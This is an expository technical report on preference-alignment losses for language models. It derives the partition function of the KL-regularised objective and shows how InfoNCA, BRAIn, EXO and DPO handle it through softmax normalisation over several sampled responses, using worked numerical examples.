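# Normalising over several sampled responses in preference alignment losses

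## What is the partition function, and why does one response per prompt leave it unknown?

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start from a model that already writes fluent text and adjust its parameters so that it gives more high-scoring responses. The scores come from people, from another model, or from an automatic check such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. Developers also penalise the model for moving far from the starting model. The best possible trade-off between the score and this penalty has a short formula, but the formula contains a sum over every response the model could give, called the partition function, which nobody can compute.

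A loss is the number that training minimises. Several losses, including InfoNCA, NCA, EXO and BRAIn, avoid the sum by taking K responses to each prompt and normalising over only those, so that the K weights add up to one. DPO, an older and much better known method, uses pairs of responses. The advantages and drawbacks of normalising over K responses depend on where the sum comes from, so the derivation comes first.

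### The objective and its solution

A prompt x is the input to a language model, and a response y is one complete output. A model π gives each response a probability π(y|x), computed token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The reference model μ is the fixed model from which training starts. The policy π_θ is the model being trained, with parameters θ. The reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response.

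The penalty for drifting uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same responses, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses drawn from p. Logarithms are natural throughout. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). KL(p‖q) usually differs from KL(q‖p).

For each prompt, the aim is to find the π that maximises

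E_π[ r(x,y) ] − α KL(π‖μ)

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. The number α, the reward temperature, sets the price of drift. This notation follows Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, the paper that introduced InfoNCA and NCA. Many other papers write β for α, but β has a different job here, which comes up below.

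Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whatever scores highest. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, argues against this because a learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was built on, and because a policy that collapses onto one high-scoring answer loses its variety. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, adds that the penalty makes the problem well posed. For instance, when many responses tie for the top reward, the problem has exactly one solution with the penalty but many without it.

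The solution takes only a few lines. Writing the KL term as an average over π lets the two parts merge:

E_π[ r ] − α KL(π‖μ) = −α E_π[ log( π / (μ exp(r/α)) ) ]

The product μ exp(r/α) is nearly a probability distribution over responses. It is never negative, but it need not add up to one. Dividing by its total repairs that. The total is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y μ(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/α )

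and the repaired distribution is the target policy,

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/α ) / Z(x)

Replacing μ exp(r/α) by Z π* in the merged expression gives

E_π[ r ] − α KL(π‖μ) = α log Z(x) − α KL(π‖π*)

On the right-hand side, π appears only inside the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. So π* is the optimum, and α log Z(x) is the highest value any policy can reach on that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues credit the result to earlier work, the oldest being a 2007 paper on robot control. Lambert's chapter on direct alignment in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full algebra.

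The rest of the report uses one small example. The prompt is a question with a checkable answer, which the reference model gets right with probability 0.1. A correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and α is about 0.455, chosen so that exp(1/α) = 9.

| Answer | μ | Reward r | exp(r/α) | μ × exp(r/α) | Target π* | π* / μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 |
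| Wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Total | 1 | | | Z = 1.8 | 1 | |

The target policy is right half the time and scores 0.27 on the objective, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged reference model μ. A policy that was always right would score only about −0.05, because its KL divergence from μ would be log 10. A smaller α would reduce the penalty for diverging from μ and move the target policy closer to always being right.

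### Why nobody can add up the terms

The sum in Z(x) runs over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of twenty tokens, and real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The mathematics sets no limit on length, so the sum has infinitely many terms. Computing each term requires a pass through the reference model and a reward.

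Z(x) is the average of exp(r/α) over responses drawn from μ, so it can be estimated by sampling, but how well this works depends on the rewards. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) analysed rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, a rough model of what a learned reward model produces. With α = 0.1, they found that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples. Because of the exponential, nearly all of the average at that temperature comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, and a response that good appears roughly once in 10^23 draws. An ordinary sample contains none of them, so its estimate is far too low.

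Estimating Z takes far fewer draws when rewards are 0 or 1. In the running example, about 180 draws bring the standard error down to a tenth of Z. That is feasible for one prompt but takes a lot of computation for a training set of many thousands. A smaller α raises the number of draws needed, towards 900 in this example as α approaches zero.

Matrenok and colleagues also showed that Z(x) depends on the responses only through their rewards. All responses with the same reward share the same factor exp(r/α), so one can group them and add up their reference probabilities. This is why the example needs two terms and not 10^100. (Their own method uses the fact by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference model's rewards, which gives Z a known value.) With 0/1 rewards and exp(1/α) = 9, grouping gives

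Z = 1 + 8p

where p is the probability that the reference model answers correctly. Z therefore measures how easy the prompt is for the reference model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, put a close relative of this relation to work. They train a network to output Z, with a recent copy of the policy in the place of μ, and read each prompt's approximate accuracy off it in order to pick prompts of middling difficulty.

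### One equation with two unknowns

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives an identity that holds for every response:

r(x,y)/α = log( π*(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) + log Z(x)

In the example, this equation gives 2.20 = 1.61 + 0.59 for the correct answer and 0 = −0.59 + 0.59 for the wrong one.

Suppose the training data contain only one scored response to the prompt. The reward is known, and the reference model gives μ(y|x), but the target probability π*(y|x) and the offset log Z(x) are both unknown. One equation can't determine both, because a higher target probability with a lower offset fits it equally well.

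Ignoring the offset gives probabilities that do not sum to one. A developer who set log Z to zero after seeing only the correct answer would conclude that its probability should rise ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, while one who saw only a wrong answer would conclude that the wrong answers' total probability should stay at 0.9. These add up to 1.8, which is the value of Z that both left out.

The size of the reward doesn't help either, because its zero point is arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Adding 1 to both rewards in the example raises Z from 1.8 to 16.2, but the target probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.5. A reward of 1 alone therefore can't determine whether a response's probability should rise or fall. Before the shift, it belonged to the correct answer, whose probability should rise fivefold,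 and after the shift it belongs to the wrong answer, whose probability should fall.

A single offset also won't work for every prompt. If the reference model is right once in a hundred tries, Z is 1.08 and a correct answer should become 8.3 times as probable. If it is right half the time, Z is 5 and the factor is 1.8. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) write in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that KTO, a method for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. They argue that KTO's simplifying assumptions bias it towards worse policies.

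A second response to the same prompt changes the situation, because the offset is the same for both. Subtracting one identity from the other removes it:

r(x,y₁)/α − r(x,y₂)/α = log( π*(y₁|x) / μ(y₁|x) ) − log( π*(y₂|x) / μ(y₂|x) )

In the example, 2.20 − 0 = 1.61 − (−0.59). The left side contains only known rewards. On the right side, a training loss can replace π* with the policy π_θ and measure how much the two sides differ. DPO relies on this cancellation.

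The quantity that such losses work with is the implicit reward,

r_θ(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / μ(y|x) )

which is the policy's log-ratio to the reference model, scaled by a coefficient β. The example uses β = 1, so that matching differences in implicit reward to differences in r/α leads to π* itself. At the target, the implicit reward is 1.61 for the correct answer and −0.59 for the wrong one.

The subtraction determines the gap between those two numbers but not their level. In the example, the level can still be worked out because "correct" and "wrong" cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to one. Two actual responses are only two of 10^100 possibilities, so their probabilities need not add up to one and the level stays unknown.

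### Ways round the unknown offset

Methods that keep the raw reward mostly handle the partition function Z(x) in one of three ways. Some compare responses to the same prompt, so that log Z(x) cancels. Others estimate Z(x) from samples, as *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does with 24 reference responses per prompt. Others learn it with a second network alongside the policy, as Richemond and colleagues and *FlowRL* (2025) do.

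To compare more than two responses, we can use the softmax, which turns any K numbers into K positive weights that add up to one. It exponentiates each number, then divides by the sum of the exponentials. For 2.20 and 0, the values of r/α in the example, it gives 0.9 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to all K numbers leaves the weights unchanged, so log Z(x) has no effect on a softmax over responses to one prompt.

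The cross-entropy −Σ p_i log q_i measures how badly predicted weights q fit target weights p. It equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which does not depend on q. With p fixed, lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the KL divergence, and the minimum, which is generally above zero, lies at q = p. For targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.69 when both predictions are 0.5 and 0.33 when the predictions match the targets.

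The remaining tool, importance sampling, is useful because the quantities of interest are averages over the target policy, and nobody can yet draw responses from it. One can instead draw from another distribution and multiply each sample by a weight, the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the sampling distribution (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). The result is correct on average, provided the sampling distribution can produce every sample that contributes to the target average. For responses from μ and averages over π*, the weight is exp(r/α)/Z(x), which is 5 for a correct answer and 0.56 for a wrong one.

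Those weights contain Z(x) again. Owen handles unknown constants by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in the sample. Z(x) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so each self-normalised weight is exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α), the softmax of r/α over the K responses. Plain importance sampling is unbiased at any sample size, whereas the law of large numbers guarantees only that the self-normalised estimate converges to the correct value as K grows.

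## How does comparing several sampled responses remove the partition function?

Statisticians faced the problem of an unknown normalising constant long before language model alignment. One solution was to replace fitting a probability distribution with a classification task, in which the constant either becomes an ordinary parameter or cancels. InfoNCA applies this idea to responses and rewards.

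### Telling data from noise

An unnormalised model gives the relative plausibility of every possible observation, but nobody can compute the total that would turn these numbers into probabilities. Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This fails if the unknown total is treated as one more parameter, because lowering it always makes the data look more probable.

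Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, got round this with a classifier. They mixed the observed data with artificial noise from a known distribution and trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart. With equal amounts of data and noise, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an observation u is real:

p_m(u) / ( p_m(u) + p_n(u) )

Here p_m is the model and p_n is the noise distribution. An observation three times as likely under the model as under the noise is real data with probability 3/4. Classification gives the scale of p_m a correct value, because the classifier labels too much noise as data if the scale is too high and too much data as noise if it is too low.

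Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) later gave a longer treatment in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*. They proved that with unlimited data the objective has a single maximum, at the true data distribution, provided the noise has non-zero probability wherever the data do. This holds even though nothing forces the model to add up to one during training. They also recommended noise that resembles the data, since a classifier can tell very different noise from the data without learning much about the data's structure.

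In alignment, the target policy π* replaces the data and the reference model μ replaces the noise. The coverage condition holds because π* is μ multiplied by a positive factor. π* and μ are most similar when the reward temperature α is large.

InfoNCE, the direct ancestor of InfoNCA, replaces the yes-or-no question by a choice among K items. It comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who wanted a network to learn useful features of speech, images and text by predicting what comes next. They gave the network a context c, one real continuation drawn from p(x|c), and K − 1 other items drawn from p(x) without regard to the context. A scoring function f rates each item, and the loss is

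−log [ f(x_real, c) / Σ_j f(x_j, c) ]

This is the cross-entropy for picking out the real item. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible f is proportional to the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) for any number of noise items.

The K-way choice recovers the ratio only up to a common factor, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves the fractions unchanged. The yes-or-no classifier also recovers the scale, but the K-way choice never needs it. Ma and Collins (2018) proved in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that the K-way version converges to the right parameters even with one noise item per real one, and that both versions approach the efficiency of maximum likelihood as the number of noise items grows.

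### Which response came from the target policy?

Van den Oord and colleagues knew which item was real and wanted to estimate the ratio of the two distributions. In alignment, nobody can draw a response from π*, so no response can be labelled as the real one. But the ratio is known up to the constant Z(x), because π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/α)/Z(x). Chen and colleagues therefore compute the label from the rewards.

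In an imagined task, one person picks a position i between 1 and K at random, draws response y_i from π*, and draws the other K − 1 responses from μ. A second person sees all K responses and their rewards and has to say which one came from π*.

If the answer is position i, the probability of the whole group is

π*(y_i|x) Π_{j≠i} μ(y_j|x) = [ π*(y_i|x) / μ(y_i|x) ] × Π_j μ(y_j|x)

The right-hand side multiplies and divides by μ(y_i|x), so that the final product runs over all K responses and is the same whichever position is correct. Every position was equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule only requires dividing this expression by its sum over the K positions. The common product cancels:

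p_i = [ π*(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x) ] / Σ_j [ π*(y_j|x)/μ(y_j|x) ]

Each ratio equals exp(r/α)/Z(x), so Z(x) cancels too, leaving

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

These are the soft labels, the softmax of r/α over the K responses. (The proposition in the main text of Chen and colleagues' paper omits α, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.) They are also the self-normalised importance weights from the end of the previous section, and here p_i is also the probability that response i is the one from the target policy.

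If one of four responses in the running example is correct, the exponentiated rewards are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. The correct response came from π* with probability 9/12 = 0.75, and each wrong response with probability 1/12. The calculation uses neither Z = 1.8 nor the reference model's accuracy of 0.1.

The same reasoning works with the trained policy π_θ in the place of π*. The model's prediction for position i is then the ratio π_θ/μ for that response, divided by the sum of the K ratios. Chen and colleagues write this with the implicit reward r_θ:

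q_i = exp(r_θ(x,y_i)) / Σ_j exp(r_θ(x,y_j))

When β = 1, exp(r_θ) equals π_θ/μ, and q_i is the posterior probability that response i is the special one, assuming the special response came from π_θ.

### From the task to a loss

Maximum likelihood now means choosing θ so that log q_i, at the true position i, is as high as possible on average over many rounds of the task. No one can run the task, because one response in each round has to come from π*. Importance sampling solves this: all K responses can come from μ if each round carries the weight π*(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x). Averaging over the K possible positions gives the ideal loss:

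L_ideal = −E_{y_1,…,y_K from μ} [ (1/K) Σ_i ( exp(r_i/α) / Z(x) ) log q_i ]

Chen and colleagues leave out the constant 1/K, which does not affect the optimum. They proved that, for any K above one and a sufficiently flexible model, the loss is lowest when q_i = p_i for every group of responses. That happens when

r_θ(x,y) = r(x,y)/α + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt.

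The partition function cancelled from the soft labels because they concern only which response within a given group came from π*. It reappears as part of a weight in the average, which also depends on how often each group occurs. The task produces groups with good answers more often than plain sampling from μ does, and the factor exp(r_i/α)/Z(x) corrects for this.

For a single prompt, 1/Z(x) is a constant, so leaving it out would not change that prompt's optimum. Lu, Chen and colleagues had already built a loss of this kind in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used it to steer diffusion models, which generate images or a robot's actions by removing noise in small steps. Their first version weights each log-probability by the raw exponential, and they proved that its optimum is exact for every K above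 one. Several of them later wrote the InfoNCA paper.

Raw exponentials are hard to train with. A reward of 10 at α = 0.01 gives exp(1000), which is too large for a standard 64-bit floating-point number. Even without overflow, one high score can dominate a training step. Lu and colleagues therefore divided each weight by the sum of the weights in its group. They reported that this made training much more stable. They also noted that it may bias the objective, though less so as K grows.

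Chen and colleagues make the same change by estimating Z(x) from the group itself:

Z(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

With four responses in the running example, this estimate can only be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, depending on how many are correct, while the true value is 1.8. Putting the estimate into the ideal loss cancels the 1/K and turns each weight into a soft label. The result, for one prompt, is the InfoNCA loss:

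L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

It is the cross-entropy between the soft labels and the softmax of the implicit rewards. In pseudocode:

```
for each prompt x with responses y_1..y_K and rewards r_1..r_K:
    p = softmax(r / α)                             # soft labels
    s_i = β * (log π_θ(y_i|x) - log μ(y_i|x))      # implicit rewards
    q = softmax(s)                                 # predictions
    loss = -sum_i p_i * log q_i
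    change θ to lower the loss
```

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Labelling the data also takes little effort, because rating K responses takes K judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2.

Only the KL part of the loss reaches zero when r_θ = r/α + C(x), not the whole loss, as Chen and colleagues write. With one correct answer in four, the loss starts at log 4 = 1.39 and cannot fall below 0.84, the entropy of the soft labels. The model may therefore already fit the labels perfectly when the training loss levels off well above zero.

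Subtracting log μ inside the implicit reward is essential. Without it, the best fit would be proportional to exp(r/(αβ)) alone, and all responses with the same reward would be equally probable, however improbable they were under the reference model. Chen and colleagues tried this version on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on MT-bench, a question set that uses GPT-4 to mark answers out of ten, fell from 6.45 before training to 4.65, while the ordinary InfoNCA loss raised it to 7.63.

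The derivation assumes that the responses come from μ, but the training data in that experiment came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by various language models and rated by GPT-4. With such data, the soft labels no longer give the probability that a response came from π*. The target policy π* still fits these labels perfectly, because the identity r/α = log(π*/μ) + log Z(x) holds for every response, regardless of its source. However, the source affects which responses the loss compares, and therefore where an imperfectly fitted policy will be most accurate.

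### The gradient

The logarithm of q_i is r_θ(x,y_i) minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Since the soft labels add up to one, the loss becomes

L = −Σ_i p_i r_θ(x,y_i) + log Σ_j exp( r_θ(x,y_j) )

Differentiating with respect to one implicit reward gives −p_i from the first term and q_i from the second. The implicit reward is β log π_θ minus a part that does not depend on θ, so its gradient is β ∇log π_θ. Together:

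∇L = −β Σ_i (p_i − q_i) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes up the log-probability of each response whose soft label exceeds the prediction and pushes down the others. Each push is proportional to the gap between the soft label and the prediction.

At the start of training, π_θ equals μ, every implicit reward is zero, and each of the four predictions is 0.25. The table shows one step of gradient descent with β = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses a step size of 1 and treats the four implicit rewards as separate numbers. In a real model, the responses share parameters, so changing one reward also changes the others.

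| Response | Soft label p | Prediction q at start | Weight p − q | Implicit reward after one step | Prediction after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.750 | 0.250 | +0.500 | +0.500 | 0.394 |
| Wrong (each of three) | 0.083 | 0.250 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.202 |

The loss drops from 1.39 to 1.10. The next step has the same form but is smaller, with a weight of +0.356 on the correct answer. The steps shrink to zero when the correct answer's implicit reward is log 9 = 2.20 above each of the others. This is the target policy's gap of 1.61 − (−0.59) from the previous section.

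The weights in the table always add up to zero because the soft labels and the predictions each add up to one. The loss therefore constrains only the differences between implicit rewards and leaves C(x) in the optimum undetermined.

A group in which every response has the same reward provides little training signal. Its soft labels are equal, so all the weights are zero at the start of training. In the example, four responses from the reference model are all wrong with probability 0.9⁴, so about 66% of the groups for such a prompt contribute nothing to the first step. Later in training, these groups only pull their responses' log-ratios back towards equality.

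Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) derived the same gradient differently in *BRAIn*. They treat the reference model as a prior over responses and the event that a response is good as evidence. Under a standard model of human preferences, the posterior is the target policy π*. They then fit the trained policy to π* by importance sampling with self-normalised weights. At first, this gives the gradient of ordinary weighted imitation, Σ_i p_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x).

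All the weights in that sum are positive. In the example, training would push up the probability of the correct answer with weight 0.75 and that of each wrong answer with weight 0.083. With unlimited samples this would be harmless, because probabilities must add up to one and a strong push on good answers takes probability away from bad ones. With only a few samples, though, part of each training step pushes the policy to imitate bad responses.

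Pandey and colleagues correct this by subtracting an estimate of the average of ∇log π_θ over the policy's own responses. The true average is zero because the total probability is always one. Their estimate uses the same K samples, again with self-normalised weights, and equals Σ_i q_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x). It is generally not zero, and subtracting it leaves the weights p_i − q_i. When the samples come from μ, this is InfoNCA's gradient at β = 1, with the sign reversed because Pandey and colleagues maximise their objective. The subtraction improved their results considerably, and they proved that π* remains the only minimum of the resulting loss for a finite number of samples.

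Unlike InfoNCA, their method also corrects for samples drawn from a distribution other than μ, by dividing by that distribution's probabilities when computing both sets of weights. They use this to draw new responses from the policy as it improves.

### What α and β do

The theorem of Chen and colleagues about the ideal loss gives π* as the optimal policy, but it defines the policy as proportional to μ exp(r_θ), with no β. The practical loss uses r_θ = β log(π_θ/μ), and this changes the answer. At a perfect fit,

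β log( π_θ(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) = r(x,y)/α + C(x)

Dividing by β and exponentiating gives

π_θ(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) exp( r(x,y) / (αβ) )

The fitted policy has the same form as π*, but its temperature is αβ, so it equals π* only when β = 1. The table shows the effect of β in the running example, where α stays at 0.455 and the soft labels therefore stay the same.

| β | Effective temperature αβ | exp(1/(αβ)) | Fitted policy's chance of a correct answer |
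| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.910 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.228 | 81 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.114 | 6,561 | 0.999 |

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved the matching result in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, which introduced EXO. They show in Theorem 3.1 that the optimal policy has temperature β_π β_r, where β_r is their notation for α and β_π is their notation for β. They also give the InfoNCA loss as a generalisation of DPO to K responses with rewards. EXO uses the same two softmax distributions but compares them in the opposite direction.

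The proof also shows why a smaller β produces a more extreme policy. The loss fits a blend proportional to π_θ^β μ^(1−β), rather than π_θ itself, with weight β on the policy and 1 − β on the reference model. Because the policy is only part of the blend, it has to overshoot π* for the blend to match π*. With β = 0.5 in the example, the fitted policy is right with probability 0.9 and the reference model with probability 0.1, so their equal blend is right with probability 0.5, which matches the target.

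Many pairs of α and β have the same product and so the same optimum. Setting α = 0.228 and β = 1, for example, also leads to a policy that is right 90% of the time. But the soft label of one correct answer among four is then 0.96 instead of 0.75, so training starts with a stronger push on that answer. Ji and colleagues describe a range of such choices, from β carrying the entire penalty, as in DPO, to α carrying it, as in PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In their experiments, the individual values of α and β mattered as well as their product.

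By default, Chen and colleagues set both α and β to 0.01, which makes the effective temperature 0.0001. UltraFeedback's ratings run from 0 to 10. At the optimum, a response rated one point above another would have a log-ratio to the reference model 10,000 higher, so the policy would in effect always give the highest-rated answer. Training probably stops far short of this optimum. With four responses, the prediction for the best one passes 0.99 when its log-ratio leads the others by about 570, and by then the gradient has almost vanished. Chen and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate.

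At such settings, the formula for the optimum is a poor guide to the trained policy. A small α makes the soft labels nearly all-or-nothing, so reducing it further changes little. β still matters because it determines how far the log-ratios must move for the predictions to match the labels. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that MT-bench scores depended more on β than on α when they varied α from 0.01 to 3.33 and β from 0.0003 to 1.

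## What do these losses become when only two responses are used?

With two responses per prompt, InfoNCA closely resembles DPO, but it uses numerical rewards as data rather than choices between two responses.

### The DPO loss

Suppose a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. DPO's training data record the prompt x, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser). To connect such choices with rewards, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

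P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a reward difference of 2.20 gives 0.9. Because the model assigns each response a single reward, it rules out circular preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Only the difference in rewards matters, so log Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues replace the hidden rewards with the policy's implicit rewards and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice:

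L_DPO = −log σ( r_θ(x,y_w) − r_θ(x,y_l) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, m below.

Bradley–Terry rewards have a fixed scale, since a difference of 2.20 always means odds of nine to one. Ratings and automatic checks have no such scale, but using r/α as the Bradley–Terry reward gives them one. The value of α then also determines how often the response with the higher r is preferred.

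### Setting K to two

With two responses, InfoNCA's soft label for y₁ is

p₁ = exp(r₁/α) / ( exp(r₁/α) + exp(r₂/α) ) = σ( (r₁ − r₂)/α )

The prediction simplifies in the same way to q₁ = σ(m), where m = r_θ(x,y₁) − r_θ(x,y₂). The loss becomes

L = −p₁ log σ(m) − (1 − p₁) log σ(−m)

Suppose y₁ has the higher reward. As α approaches zero, (r₁ − r₂)/α grows without limit and p₁ approaches 1. The second term vanishes, and the first becomes the DPO loss with y₁ as the chosen response. Chen and colleagues derive this reduction and call DPO a special case of InfoNCA.

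InfoNCA reduces to DPO only when there are two responses and α approaches zero. With two responses and a finite α, the second term of the loss remains. With four responses and α near zero, the loss is −log q for the best response, but the denominator of q still has four terms. Chen and colleagues' default of α = 0.01 is very close to the small-α limit, since a gap of one rating point puts the better response's soft label within about 4 × 10^−44 of 1.

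Ji and colleagues reach DPO from the same K-response loss without taking a limit. They set K to two and replace the soft labels with a person's choice, which gives the chosen response a label of 1 and the rejected response a label of 0. (The other losses do not turn into DPO at K = 2: NCA also constrains each response's own log-ratio, and EXO reverses the KL divergence.)

Ties are an exception. If r₁ = r₂, the soft label is 0.5 at every α, however small, and the loss is lowest at m = 0. DPO has no equivalent because a tied pair has no winner. Ties are common with 0/1 rewards. In the running example, two responses from the reference model have the same reward 82% of the time, usually because both are wrong.

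A developer who wants to use a tied pair in DPO could toss a coin to pick the winner. The average of the DPO loss over the two outcomes is −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m), which is InfoNCA's loss for a tie. The same idea works for pairs with different rewards.

### An exact link at every temperature

Imagine that people label a pair according to the Bradley–Terry model with rewards r/α. They prefer y₁ with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/α), which is the soft label p₁. If they do, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), and otherwise it is −log σ(−m). The expected DPO loss is therefore

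p₁ × [ −log σ(m) ] + (1 − p₁) × [ −log σ(−m) ]

This is the two-response InfoNCA loss. The equality holds for every α and every policy, so the gradients also agree on average.

The table shows a check of this on one correct and one wrong answer from the running example. People prefer the correct answer with probability 0.9, and m is the correct answer's implicit reward minus the wrong answer's.

| Margin m | DPO loss if people choose the correct answer | DPO loss if they choose the wrong answer | Expected DPO loss = InfoNCA loss |
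| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.20 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 | 0.800 |

The expected loss is lowest at 2.20, the margin of the target policy when β = 1.

Soft labels give the same average gradient as randomly drawn labels, but without the noise. At the start of training, a soft label of 0.9 pushes the correct answer up with weight 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A drawn label gives a weight of +0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, which also averages 0.4 but has a standard deviation of 0.3.

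People's choices can also provide soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats each binary label as one draw from a Bradley–Terry distribution, so averaging the labels of several raters estimates the underlying probability. A Bradley–Terry model with a reward function can also estimate it directly, as in InfoNCA's soft labels.

### Finite and unlimited margins

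In the table, the loss for a pair where people choose the correct answer keeps falling as the margin grows. If every label for a pair favours the same response, DPO has no finite optimum.

The gradients differ in the same way. With soft labels, the update to the better response has weight p₁ − σ(m). This weight is zero at m = (r₁ − r₂)/α and negative for larger margins, so the update shrinks them. With a hard label (exactly 1 or 0), the weight is 1 − σ(m), which is always positive.

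However, the margin grows more slowly as training continues. Under the simplifications of the earlier gradient example, the DPO margin is about 5.3 after 100 steps and 7.6 after 1,000. A short training run therefore ends with a moderate margin, whose size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on how much better the chosen response is.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as overfitting, with the chosen response's probability going to 1 and the rejected one's to 0. Only the rejected response's probability has to fall, because the margin can grow without limit even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls faster.

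The problem remains even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the exact link holds for averages over many labels, and a typical dataset has only one label per pair. If people would prefer the correct answer nine times out of ten, the dataset still contains a single choice, and a flexible enough model can fit that choice with an ever larger margin. Opposite labels on similar pairs limit this growth only if the model treats those pairs alike.

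Azar and colleagues raised this concern in the paper that introduced IPO, an alternative to DPO. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that the separate reward model in older methods acts as a regulariser. DPO removes that model, so its policies can become nearly deterministic.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which is lowest when the implicit reward margin is 1/2. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, this target is the same for every pair. InfoNCA's target, by contrast, depends on the rewards. In the running example, it is 2.20 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.022 for a gap of 0.01.

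A finite target for the training pairs also does little to control the policy on other prompts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on dialogue preferences with either DPO or IPO made models markedly worse at mathematics and commonsense questions.

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) compared hard and soft labels directly. Their soft label is σ(γ × the difference in quality), so their version of DPO is two-response InfoNCA with γ = 1/α. They chose γ by accuracy on held-out data and trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the models' MT-bench scores out of ten.

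| Model and training data | Before training | DPO, hard labels | Soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On UltraFeedback, the differences are too small to mean much. They are larger on the Reddit data, where the quality of a response is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Training with hard labels on that data made the 7B model worse. Kim, Seo and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisy. Soft labels should help most in such data, because a narrow lead in votes gives a label near 0.5, whereas a hard label treats it as a certain win. IPO scored only 6.50 with the 7B model on UltraFeedback, so a finite margin alone is not enough for good results.

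### One choice among K, or many pairs?

A developer with four scored responses can use one four-way softmax, as InfoNCA does, or split the group into six pairs and add up six two-response losses. If the pairs have Bradley–Terry soft labels, each pair's loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards differ by (r_i − r_j)/α, and r_θ = r/α + C(x) meets all six conditions. This is also InfoNCA's optimum, so a sufficiently flexible model learns the same policy from either loss.

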